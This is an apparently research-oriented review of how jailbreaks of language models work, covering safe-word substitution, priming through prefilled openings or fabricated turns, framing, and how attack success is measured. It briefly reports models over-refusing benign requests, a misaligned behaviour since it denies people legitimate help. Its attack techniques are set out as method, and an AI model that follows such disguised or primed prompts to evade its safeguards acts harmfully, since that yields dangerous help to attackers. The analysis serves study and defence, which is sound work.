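# Priming and safe-word substitution in jailbreaks: why benign-looking context can raise attack success

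## How a model refuses, and what priming and word substitution are

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its safety training taught it to refuse. Developers train chat models to decline requests for working malware or help with a weapon, for example, and a reply that declines is a refusal. A model can refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Some of the wordings that work are conspicuous, such as strings of apparently random characters, while others read as ordinary prose. An attacker may replace unsafe words with harmless ones (safe-word substitution), add text that makes an answer more likely without restating the harmful content (priming), or present the request as part of a role, a story or a job (framing). Published attacks often combine these changes, which raises the question of whether one amplifies another, meaning that it raises an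 attack's success more when combined with another change than when used alone.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, it computes the probability of every possible next token, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ), where θ stands for the numbers the model learned in training. *Intrinsic Model Weaknesses* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the last step of this computation. The network assigns each vocabulary item k a score zₖ, and the probability of k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over every item j in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces a refusal token by token, like any other text. Unless the software always picks the most probable token, the choice is partly random, so the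 same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on another.

A language model turns incoming tokens into final scores through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list from the token's own numbers and those of the tokens before it. The list for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, write hidden states as Φ = φ_ℓ(X), a vector of d numbers that the layers up to ℓ compute from the prompt X. Because hidden states depend on context, the word "bank" has different numbers after "river" than after "savings". In the usual chat model, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a sentence at the end of a prompt cannot change the hidden states of the words before it, though it can affect everything that follows.

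A hidden state h is a list of d numbers, so it can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed vector w of d numbers, and the product w·h = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d measures how far h lies along it. If this product is high whenever a model goes on to refuse and low whenever it answers, then w is a candidate for a refusal signal, the part of the hidden states that makes a refusal more likely.

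Researchers look for such directions by training a linear classifier, or probe, on hidden states from two groups of prompts. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained its probe on harmful prompts that a model had refused and on harmless prompts. These groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the probe may respond to a harm signal (whatever separates harmful from harmless requests) as readily as to a refusal signal. Even if the probe predicts well, the model may not use the direction. To show that it does, an experimenter has to push the hidden states along w and see whether the replies change.

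### How training teaches refusal

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer gives the model prompts together with the replies it should imitate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes training data that combines ordinary instructions and their answers with harmful prompts and refusals. Training minimises −Σ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), which makes each token of the desired reply more probable given the prompt x and the reply so far. According to earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, which the paper cites, making refusal pairs about 5% of the data is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

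Developers add training on preferences. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's choices between replies determine what the training rewards. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. They distinguish this from filters, which are separate software that screens the model's inputs or outputs.

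A bare refusal in the training data doesn't show which feature of the request called for it, so a model can learn to refuse based on the wrong feature. This can lead to over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) give the example of someone asking where to shoot a good photo, which shares a verb with a question about shooting a person. They split the replies used in safety training into a stock refusal statement and a reason. Training on the stock statements pushed models towards superficial cues, while training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. Kim and Kim studied excessive caution, but a model that relies on superficial cues could also miss a harmful request phrased in innocent-looking words, which is why word substitution is of interest.

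Models also refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that standard models learn these refusals and safety refusals from different data and at different stages of training. A scrambled request might trigger either kind, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that the model has detected harm.

Since 2025 the boundary between refusal and compliance has also become less sharp. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI had traditionally trained its ChatGPT models either to comply in full or to refuse outright, which was brittle when a prompt obscured the user's intent. The paper describes a different reward for GPT-5, which penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits both direct and indirect help. A model trained this way may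 explain a doubtful subject in general terms but leave out the operational detail. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places this change within a wider move in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Such replies are neither refusals nor harmful compliance (giving the harmful help the user asked for), so counting refusals becomes a less reliable way to count jailbreaks.

### How researchers measure attack success

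The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered harmfully. Mazeika and colleagues write it as (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y), where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to test prompt xᵢ, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and c is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model.

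Much of the literature takes its requests from AdvBench, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Its harmful behaviours are phrased as instructions, and an attack counts as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry the instruction out. The list is repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours, 110 of them involving images, and it reserves 410 for testing so that attackers and defenders do not tune on them. It also fixes reply length at 512 tokens. Under phrase-matching judges, changing the length alone had moved the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%.

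A phrase-matching judge counts a success whenever a reply contains none of a list of refusal expressions. Nonsense passes this test. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how much difference that makes, and paid five people to rate replies to jailbreak prompts, which gave 1,361 rated replies from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and a model without safety tuning. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated the human score by 0.48 on average. It also ranked the 17 jailbreak methods in an order that ran against the human ranking (a correlation of −0.39). Their own judge, StrongREJECT, computes

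score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its average error was 0.012. Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as less guarded, so that what comes out is often useless.

The disagreement persists in recent work. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results in three ways. The table gives mean ASR for translation into rarely used languages, DeepInception (which wraps a request in layers of fiction) and prompts that use persuasion techniques.

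| Attack | Phrase matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation gap is easy to explain because 31 of the 50 final Vicuna replies that the team reviewed merely translated the request back into English. The other gaps are harder to attribute to a particular judge, since the team had no independent labels for individual replies.

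Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges against two sets of human labels. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set. The weakest, taken from JailbreakBench, gives a single overall verdict. On a set without explicit refusals, people confirmed only 64.7% of the successes it reported. Judges can also undercount successes. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, found that the safety classifier Llama Guard counted 66% of attacks on Llama 2-7B as successful, while a team member labelling by hand counted 91%. They suspected that Llama Guard misclassified some harmful replies because they contained apologetic phrases.

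The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of attempts as much as on the judge. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three conventions: average the success over all attempts at a request, count a request as a success if any of N attempts succeeds, or count it as a success if any of several attack variants succeeds. These conventions can give very different rates. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, and Nguyen and colleagues note that a 1% chance grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. They also put unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B a hundred times each, with no jailbreak, and measured an ASR of 50% under the StrongREJECT criteria.

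*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Rates for priming and substitution from separate papers rarely meet the first condition, because the papers differ in attempts, requests and definitions of success. The useful comparisons are between conditions in the same experiment that differ only in the change under study.

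### Safe-word substitution and its two forms

Safe-word substitution replaces the unsafe words in a prompt with innocuous ones, so the model has to recover the intended meaning from the context. People disguised words this way before there were chatbot refusals to get around. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) describes users who replaced explicit hate-speech terms with benign words that carried a hidden meaning.

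The harmless question "How long do I bake a cake made with butter and eggs?" becomes "How long do I bake a bridge made with gravel and lanterns?" when its nouns are replaced. The prompt can include a key that defines "bridge" as cake, "gravel" as butter and "lanterns" as eggs. Or it can leave the meanings to be inferred from context. If earlier sentences describe someone creaming gravel with sugar, beating in two lanterns and taking a golden bridge out of the oven, a reader soon works out that "bridge" means cake.

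Handa, Chirmule and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Proprietary Large Language Models using Word Substitution Cipher*, used the stated form in 2024 against ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) studies the inferred form, in which a harmless word replaces a harmful one throughout several context sentences. The key in the stated form has to name both words in each pair, so a filter can find the original words if it scans the whole prompt and not only the sentence that makes the request, whereas a prompt using the inferred form need not contain them anywhere.

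Both forms can fail because the model takes the substituted words literally and discusses gravel. Handa and colleagues got such replies when they encoded safe questions, and counted them, like outright refusals, as over-defensive. If the request were harmful, a judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count the same misunderstanding as a successful attack. *JailMeter* (2026) avoids this error by requiring the reply to reflect the harmful intent correctly and answer it completely. Handa and colleagues avoided it by reading the replies themselves. However, they prompted each model twice and asked a follow-up question when a reply was harmful but vague or incomplete, so their rates describe short exchanges, not single replies.

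### Four uses of the word "priming"

In the experiment by Handa and colleagues, priming means adding one sentence that nudges the model towards producing the answer. They got their highest success rates by combining priming with word substitution. In the first version of the paper, the added sentence comes at the end of the prompt, after the request. If the models process text from left to right in the usual way, a sentence there can't change the hidden states of the disguised words, which is evidence against the idea that priming prepares the model to read those words differently. The sentence can still affect the reply, which comes after it.

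Vega and colleagues use "priming" to mean supplying the opening of the model's answer. The attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply where the model's turn begins, and the model continues from there. This requires control over the raw input, which anyone running an open-weight model has but a hosted service can withhold. In their introduction, Handa and colleagues use "priming" more broadly, to include prompts that tell the model how to start its reply. The model may decline such an instruction, whereas a supplied opening is already in place when the model starts generating.

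In *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the priming text is a fabricated earlier exchange in the conversation. The attacker presents a mildly harmful reply, written by another model, as the target model's own, then asks the target to go further.

Huang and colleagues use "priming" mainly as an analogy with psychology. In their example, a person who repeatedly hears apples mentioned then names apples as a favourite fruit. They propose that harmful context similarly puts a model into a "temporary amnesia" in which it overlooks its safety training. The analogy does not identify a separate technique. Their prompts for open-weight models end with the start of an answer, so they belong with the attacks of Vega and colleagues, which also supply the answer's opening.

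In psychology, semantic priming is a change in how readily a person processes a word after meeting one related in meaning. Someone who has just read "doctor" recognises "nurse" faster than someone who has just read "bread". Miao and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include effects such as shoppers choosing French wine more often while French accordion music plays. The shared name does not show that priming works the same way in language models. A person usually responds after the prime is gone, so its influence must persist in the person, whereas a model's prime stays in the input, available at every step of the reply, and the model's parameters do not change. Recognising a word slightly sooner is also very different from answering a request one would otherwise refuse. The formula that Huang and colleagues give for their effect adds the priming text to the material on which the next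 tokens depend, but any text in a prompt is part of that material. Evidence for a shared mechanism would have to come from experiments, for instance ones in which related text raised compliance and unrelated text of the same length and position did not.

### Framing

Framing is the role, setting or purpose in which a request appears, as distinct from what it asks for. Farzam and colleagues take the idea from framing theory, whose standard example is that people react differently to a treatment described as having "90% survival" or "10% mortality", although the two descriptions state the same fact. They treat a prompt as a function of two hidden factors, X = S(G, F), where G is the goal and F is the framing. They assume that the framing sets weights ω(F) on the rewards r and penalties b of carrying out the task, and that the model complies when ω(F)ᵀ(r − b) exceeds a learned threshold. An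 attack by framing alone would push this weighted sum over the threshold while the task stays the same. The equation motivates their detector, but they did not measure it inside a model.

The three changes affect the cake request differently. One adds a reason for asking, such as catering for a hospital or writing a kitchen scene in a novel, but keeps the words "cake", "butter" and "eggs". Substitution replaces those words and gives no reason. Priming changes neither the words nor the purpose, but adds a sentence urging the model to answer.

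Actual attacks can combine techniques. Miao and colleagues first rewrite the harmful question as academic research, security analysis, fiction or a historical case, keeping its essential keywords, and then insert the fabricated reply. Their success rates therefore reflect both the framing and the fabricated earlier turn. Measuring what each contributes would require testing the same requests with neither change, with each alone and with both.

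## Five explanations and what each predicts

Comparing the same requests with and without priming, substitution or framing can show that a technique works, but different failures could produce the same success rates. There are five main explanations, two of which concern training. Safety training may not have covered the request's wording (uncovered wordings), or the model may have learned both to follow instructions and to refuse, and the prompt makes these conflict (competing objectives). The other three concern how the model processes the prompt. The context may lower the model's estimate of how likely the request is to be harmful (lowered suspicion). A disguised word may take on its harmful meaning in layers too late to affect refusal (late meaning). Or the model may detect the harm and still not refuse (broken link).

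### Two failures of training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed both training-level explanations and used them to design attacks on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They call the problem of uncovered wordings mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous range of text, but developers teach it to refuse with a much smaller and less varied set of examples, so it can understand requests in wordings that it never learned to refuse. The paper's examples include encoded text and requests with sensitive words replaced by synonyms, so safe-word substitution is a natural case.

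On this account, a disguise works only if the model can read it, so a weaker model should be safe from disguises that only a stronger one can read. Wei and colleagues found this pattern with Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, the same as with no jailbreak, and 91% of its replies were unclear. It could not follow a harmless encoded request either. The account also predicts that training a model to refuse requests in one disguise would restore refusal for that disguise and do little for unrelated ones. It could not explain a model that kept answering harmful requests in wordings its safety training had covered well.

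According to the competing-objectives explanation, a model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict, but an attacker can make them conflict by adding an instruction that the model would normally follow but can't follow while refusing. The explanation predicts that such an instruction will make harmful answers more likely, and that a similar instruction compatible with refusing will have little effect. On GPT-4, an instruction to begin the reply with agreeable words produced harmful answers 22% of the time, compared with 6% when the instruction asked only for a greeting. Forbidding the usual language of refusal produced harmful answers 25% of the time, and inverting those rules produced none.

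On Claude v1.3, the instruction about the opening never worked alone, the instruction ruling out the language of refusal worked 16% of the time, and Base64 alone worked 38% of the time. Base64 with both instructions worked 66% of the time. This is more than 54%, the sum of the three separate rates, so the changes may have amplified one another. The evidence is incomplete, because the experiment didn't test whether the two instructions work together without Base64. To explain such results, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model may resist several techniques one at a time, yet fail when their combination takes the prompt beyond anything its safety training covered.

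Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models or more data will remove either failure. Larger models acquire new abilities, and refusal may not extend to them. For competing objectives, they point to the training method of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 builds. That method penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions and rewards it for still fitting the pretraining text, so safety training must balance refusal against both goals.

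There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. However, it also refused a harmless request presented in the same role play, and for every harmful request in the main test set, at least one other attack succeeded. These results fit both the prediction that training repairs the wordings it covers and the tendency to learn refusal from the wrong feature.

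These results are indirect, since the team could not inspect the models or their training. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reproduces both failures in an artificial setting, where each input combines "task" tokens with "text" tokens. It models competing objectives with inputs that ask for a safe task and an unsafe one at once, and uncovered wordings with a task token that safety training left out, although that training included another token with the same function. Researchers can then examine a failure whose cause they know, but in a system much simpler than a chat model.

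### Lowered suspicion as Bayesian inference

A model might refuse when it estimates that a request is likely to serve a harmful purpose, and answer when the context lowers that estimate. Bayes' rule gives how much a statement should change the estimate. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any model.

Suppose that 20% of the people who send a certain request have a harmful purpose. Suppose also that 90% of honest askers state a legitimate purpose, but only 10% of harmful askers do. After reading such a statement, the chance of a harmful purpose is

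(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%.

The statement is informative only because harmful askers seldom make it. If 90% of them made it too, the chance that the asker is harmful would be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) = 20%, the same as before the statement. The sentence is easy to type, so harmful askers have good reason to add it once they learn that it works. A model that still treated it as rare among them would estimate 2.7% instead of the correct 20%, because it would be trusting a claim that anyone can make. An employer-verified login would deserve more weight because it is harder to fake.

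The same arithmetic shows one way changes could appear to amplify each other. With the original numbers, a statement of purpose divides the odds of harm by nine, from 1:4 to 1:36, or about 2.7%. If the model treated a second claim as independent evidence of equal strength, the odds would fall to 1:324, or about 0.3%. A model that answers whenever its estimate is below 2% would refuse after either claim alone and answer after both. The attack success rate would jump because only both claims together bring the estimate below the threshold, even though each changes the odds by the same factor with or without the other. The model would also be wrong to treat the claims as independent, since one person can make both as easily as one.

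There is some evidence that chat models form estimates of this kind. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a hidden state from each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B), compressed it into 128 numbers that capture what the model infers about its user, and then wrote an altered version back. Changing the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request. On Llama, an edit switched the attribute it targeted in 78% of tests, but it also switched other attributes 37% of the time on average, so something besides intent may have contributed to the change in refusals.

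Lowered suspicion predicts that a successful prompt reduces the model's harm signal, and that text with no information about the asker's purpose does not reduce it. It therefore poorly explains the sentence Handa and colleagues added, which urges an answer without giving a reason for one. Statements of purpose are harder to classify. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* treats claims of an educational or research purpose as a case of competing objectives, because they stimulate the model's tendency to help. If that is right, the model's estimate of harm should not change. But in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the model's internal harm judgement, which favours lowered suspicion in those cases.

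### When context should change the answer

Some requests deserve different answers in different contexts, so a model that responds to context may be working properly. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to get into a locked phone. Help is appropriate if the owner has forgotten the passcode, but not if the asker wants to read an ex-partner's messages. In an exploratory test of 24 such requests, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 33% of the time with a benign context, 62% with none and 71% with a harmful one. Refusals should rise in that order, though the model still refused a third of the requests that came with a good reason. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) likewise defines a class of ambiguous requests, whose reasonable reading depends on context, and pairs each topic with a benign and a malicious scenario.

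Ignoring context also causes errors. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, even where helping raised no separate safety concern.

How much context should matter depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the purpose is harmful, B the good done by answering an honest asker and H the damage done by answering a harmful one. Answering is better than refusing when (1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently when p < B / (B + H). If the damage is ten times the benefit, the cut-off is about 9%. In the illustration above, the stated purpose lowers p from 20% to 2.7%, so the model should answer instead of refusing. If more than 36% of harmful askers made the same statement, the model should still refuse. If the damage is a thousand times the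 benefit, the cut-off is about 0.1%, and the model should refuse with or without the stated purpose.

Sensitivity to context is therefore not itself a fault. A model goes wrong when it gives too much weight to a claim that is easy to make, or lets that claim decide a case where even a small chance of harm is too much. This defence of context sensitivity does not apply to safe-word substitution. Replacing a harmful word with a harmless one gives no information about why the user wants the answer, so a model that refuses the plainly worded request has no good reason to answer the substituted version.

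Testing whether a model responds to purpose requires keeping the rest of the request the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) does this with benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each task, matched for subject, specificity and complexity. It also includes paraphrases of the dual-use version. A model that distinguishes purposes should change the help it gives across the three versions but not across the paraphrases.

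### Late meaning and the broken link

The late-meaning explanation applies only to disguised words. If the model computes refusal in an early layer, "bridge" may still mean bridge at that point and come to mean cake only in the later layers that shape the answer. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* compares this to a software bug in which a program checks a file, someone swaps the file, and the program then opens the replacement. The explanation predicts that the harm signal is weak in the layer where refusal is computed and strong in later layers. It also predicts that framing cannot work this way when the request is plainly worded, because the harmful words have their usual meaning from the start.

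The same paper offers a rival hypothesis, that the disguised word holds both meanings at once. The harmful meaning would then be strong enough to guide the answer but too weak to trigger a refusal. This would explain why a single context sentence was enough to get harmful answers from Gemma-3-27B, while further sentences led to more refusals. The late-meaning explanation could account for that result only if the extra sentences also made the harmful meaning form earlier.

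In the broken-link explanation, the model recognises the harm in time, but the context weakens the process that normally turns recognition into refusal. If so, the harm signal should stay strong at the request while the refusal signal drops where the answer begins, and restoring the refusal signal should bring the refusal back. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) report this pattern for role play in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* and call it safety-relay attenuation.

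*SafeDepth* (2026) found that a probe could read harmful intent from intermediate layers, yet in six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping one later layer turned a safe refusal into harmful compliance. This fits the broken-link explanation, which requires that detecting harm in time is not enough to secure a refusal. It also counts against a simple form of the late-meaning explanation, in which the early layers determine whether the model refuses. It does not rule out a version in which the early layers detect the harm and later layers only carry out the refusal.

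### How the explanations fit together

Gaps in safety training and late-forming meaning can both explain the same jailbreak. Suppose safety training contained only plainly worded requests. Their harmful meaning is available early, so a refusal computation that read only early layers would do well throughout training, and nothing would teach the model to check again later. This gap in training would leave the model vulnerable to wordings whose harmful meaning emerges only in later layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some support for the idea that understanding and refusal have separate origins. In OLMo-3-7B, the representation of moral content had formed by the end of pretraining, while the refusal direction was largely a product of later training. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor, where 1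 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one.

Competing objectives could also appear inside the model as a broken link between recognising harm and refusing, if the pull to continue the text outweighs the pull to refuse. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) looks for this competition in attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. It strengthens or weakens individual heads and checks whether the model's judgement of harm changes, to distinguish heads that represent harm from those that carry out a refusal.

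The lowered-suspicion and broken-link explanations conflict when applied to the same prompt, because the harm signal at the request can't both fall and stay high. But a prompt that combines several changes could exploit more than one weakness. Substitution might keep the early layers from detecting a word's meaning, while a stated purpose lowers suspicion about the content that isn't disguised. If any one warning sign is enough for a refusal, removing all of them will have a large effect even though removing just one has little, so each change would amplify the others.

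We can distinguish these explanations using internal measurements and further training, but not from the attack success rate alone. For example, if the problem is a broken link between a model's harm and refusal directions, the remedy is the one tried in *HARC* (2026), which trains the model so that the two directions move together. The table gives each explanation's predictions for a successful jailbreak.

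| Explanation | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered wordings | Weak or strong, depending on whether recognition extends to the new wording | Weak in the new wording | Refusals in that wording help there, and little elsewhere |
| Competing objectives | Strong | Weak, or outweighed by the pull to comply | More refusal examples help in part; changing what training rewards helps more |
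| Lowered suspicion | Falls | Falls with it | Examples of false claims reduce trust in them, but may increase over-refusal |
| Late meaning | Weak where refusal forms, strong in later layers | Weak | Plainly worded refusals do little; linking refusal to later layers helps |
| Broken link | Strong at the request | Falls where the answer begins | Coupling the two signals restores refusal |

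## Prompt experiments on substitution, priming and framing

Priming amplifies substitution if it adds more to the attack success rate (ASR) of disguised requests than to that of plainly worded ones. Finding out takes four conditions with the same requests: neither change, priming alone, substitution alone, and both. If A₀, A_P, A_S and A_PS are the success rates in those conditions, the interaction is

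I = (A_PS − A_S) − (A_P − A₀).

The first bracket is the gain from priming with substitution, and the second is the gain from priming without substitution. A positive I means that substitution amplifies the effect of priming. The formula can be rearranged as (A_PS − A_P) − (A_S − A₀), so priming also amplifies the effect of substitution by the same amount.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, 12% with priming and 30% with substitution. If the two gains of 10 and 28 points add up, the combination will reach 40%. A rate of 55% would mean an interaction of +15 points. The interaction would be −5 points at a rate of 35%, so a combined attack can succeed more often than either change alone even when the changes don't amplify each other.

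Whether two changes appear to interact can also depend on the scale. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if one change brings it to 95%, the next can add at most 5 points. At low rates, two changes can appear to strengthen each other in percentage points even when neither alters the other's effect on the odds. Suppose each change alone raises the rate from 2% to 10%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 5.4. If using both multiplies the odds by 5.4 twice, the rate will be about 38%. Adding the two gains would give only 18%, so the interaction is +20 points. Percentage points measure how many more requests get a harmful answer, which is what matters for risk. Odds are more useful for judging whether two changes act independently, and a result that holds on both scales is more convincing than one that holds on only one.

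### Word substitution with and without priming

In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Handa and colleagues tested word substitution and priming on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. They ran five versions of the AdvBench requests. The first left the requests unchanged. The second replaced five random words with harmless English words. The third did the same with five to nine random nouns or verbs, since most unsafe words are nouns or verbs. The fourth replaced the unsafe words with codes made of letters and digits. The fifth replaced the unsafe words with harmless English words and added a priming sentence at the end.

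| Condition | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Random words replaced with English words | 16% | 10% | 39% |
| Nouns and verbs replaced with English words | 28% | 28% | 33% |
| Unsafe words replaced with codes | 19% | 13% | 20% |
| Unsafe words replaced with English words, plus priming | 50% | 34% | 59% |

The random-word condition controls for which words the prompt hides. On ChatGPT and GPT-4, replacing nouns and verbs worked much better than replacing random words, as expected if hiding the unsafe words is important. On Gemini-Pro, replacing random words worked slightly better. The control is imperfect because random selection can hide unsafe words by chance, especially in a one-sentence request. But the Gemini-Pro result suggests that something other than hiding the unsafe words contributed to the attack's success.

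The decoding task is one possible explanation for the rise from 2% to 28% on ChatGPT. Every disguised prompt came with a key and an instruction to reconstruct the sentence and then follow it, while the plain requests had neither. The rise therefore reflects the combined effect of the replaced words, the key and the instruction. A cleaner comparison would add a similarly difficult decoding task to the plain requests but leave their harmful words visible.

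Using codes tests whether it matters that the replacements are ordinary words. Handa and colleagues had hoped that codes would do better, because a model can't drift into discussing the everyday meaning of a code. The codes did worse on all three models. Handa and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had been trained against attacks that use strings of letters and digits.

Adding priming to substitution raised the success rate by about 22 points on ChatGPT, 6 on GPT-4 and 26 on Gemini-Pro. The experiment had no condition with priming alone, so these gains may not mean that priming amplified substitution. If priming alone produced harmful answers to x% of requests, the interaction would be 24 − x points on ChatGPT, 7 − x on GPT-4 and 28 − x on Gemini-Pro. If x were 10, for example, priming would have amplified substitution on ChatGPT and Gemini-Pro, but the interaction on GPT-4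 would have been slightly negative.

The gains of 22, 6 and 26 points may also reflect more than priming. The paper's dataset description says that the prompts without priming replaced randomly selected nouns or verbs, while those with priming replaced words selected because they were unsafe. If so, the team changed both the priming and the choice of words. That choice can matter a great deal, since moving from random words to nouns and verbs had already raised the rate by 12 points on ChatGPT and 18 on GPT-4. A better choice of words could account for the whole 6-point gain on GPT-4 and perhaps much of the gain on the other two. The description may be imprecise, since the discussion of results refers to the nouns and verbs simply as the unsafe words, but then a reader can't tell which procedure the team followed.

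The GPT-4 gain is also about the same size as its margin of error. The reported percentages match whole numbers of the 520 AdvBench requests (33.65% is 175 of 520). If the two conditions are treated as independent samples of that size, the gain is about 6 points, with a 95% margin of nearly 6 points either way. The gain also varied by subject. In the terrorism category, the success rate rose from 22% to 80% on ChatGPT but fell from 20% to 18% on GPT-4. Terrorism was one of four categories, out of fifteen, in which the GPT-4 rate fell.

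Even if an experiment showed that the priming sentence raised the success rate, it would not show how. Handa and colleagues counted a success only when the model explained the harmful matter in detail, either at once or after a follow-up question. Priming could therefore raise the success rate by making vague answers more detailed, without preventing any refusals. Counting refusals, vague answers and detailed answers separately in each condition would distinguish this effect from a drop in refusals.

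### A priming-only condition, with other conditions missing

Later in 2024, Handa, Zhang and colleagues released the final version of the paper with new experiments and a new title, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and two sizes of Llama-3.1 on 50 AdvBench requests, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was safe. This version adds a priming-only condition, which produced harmful answers to none of the requests on GPT-4o, 8% on Gemini-1.5-Flash, 48% on Llama-3.1-70B and 66% on Llama-3.1-8B. Word substitution produced harmful answers to 40%, 66%, 54% and 88% of requests on the same models, respectively.

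The substitution figures appear to measure substitution combined with priming, not substitution alone, because the dataset description says that the team added priming sentences to the dataset, apparently before applying any disguise. In that case, two of the four rates are missing, those for the plain request and for substitution alone. If the substitution prompts did not include priming, the missing rates are those for the plain request and the combination.

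On the more likely reading, substitution added 40 points to priming on GPT-4o. The interaction is 40 points minus what substitution would have added without priming. It would be +30 if that figure were 10, and zero if it were 40, in which case the priming sentence contributed nothing. That figure can't be taken from the February experiment, which used different models, more requests, human labels, two attempts and follow-up questions.

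The sample is small as well. With k successes in n attempts, p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson 95% interval for the underlying rate is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 54% for 20 successes in 50 requests, and 0% to about 7% for no successes in 50. An estimate of an interaction combines the errors of four such rates. If the true rates were 2%, 10%, 30% and 40%, and the samples were independent, its margin of error would be about plus or minus 21 points with 50 requests per condition, and 6 points with 520. Using the same requests in every condition can narrow these margins, but only if the analysis compares the replies request by request.

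The priming-only figures are evidence that priming can raise attack success without any other change. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused about 95% of plain AdvBench requests, while Handa's team used priming alone to get harmful answers from the same model to 66% of their AdvBench requests. The judges and the selection of requests differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of priming's effect, but it is too large for those differences to explain easily. On GPT-4o, the same kind of priming sentence had no visible effect by itself. Whether priming needs help from another change seems to depend on the model.

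Handa and colleagues also tried a second cipher, alone and on top of word substitution. If the priming sentences were present throughout, the final version has all four conditions for this other pair of changes. For the combined condition, the table uses the best of three ways of layering the two. Its last column applies the interaction formula to the published rates.

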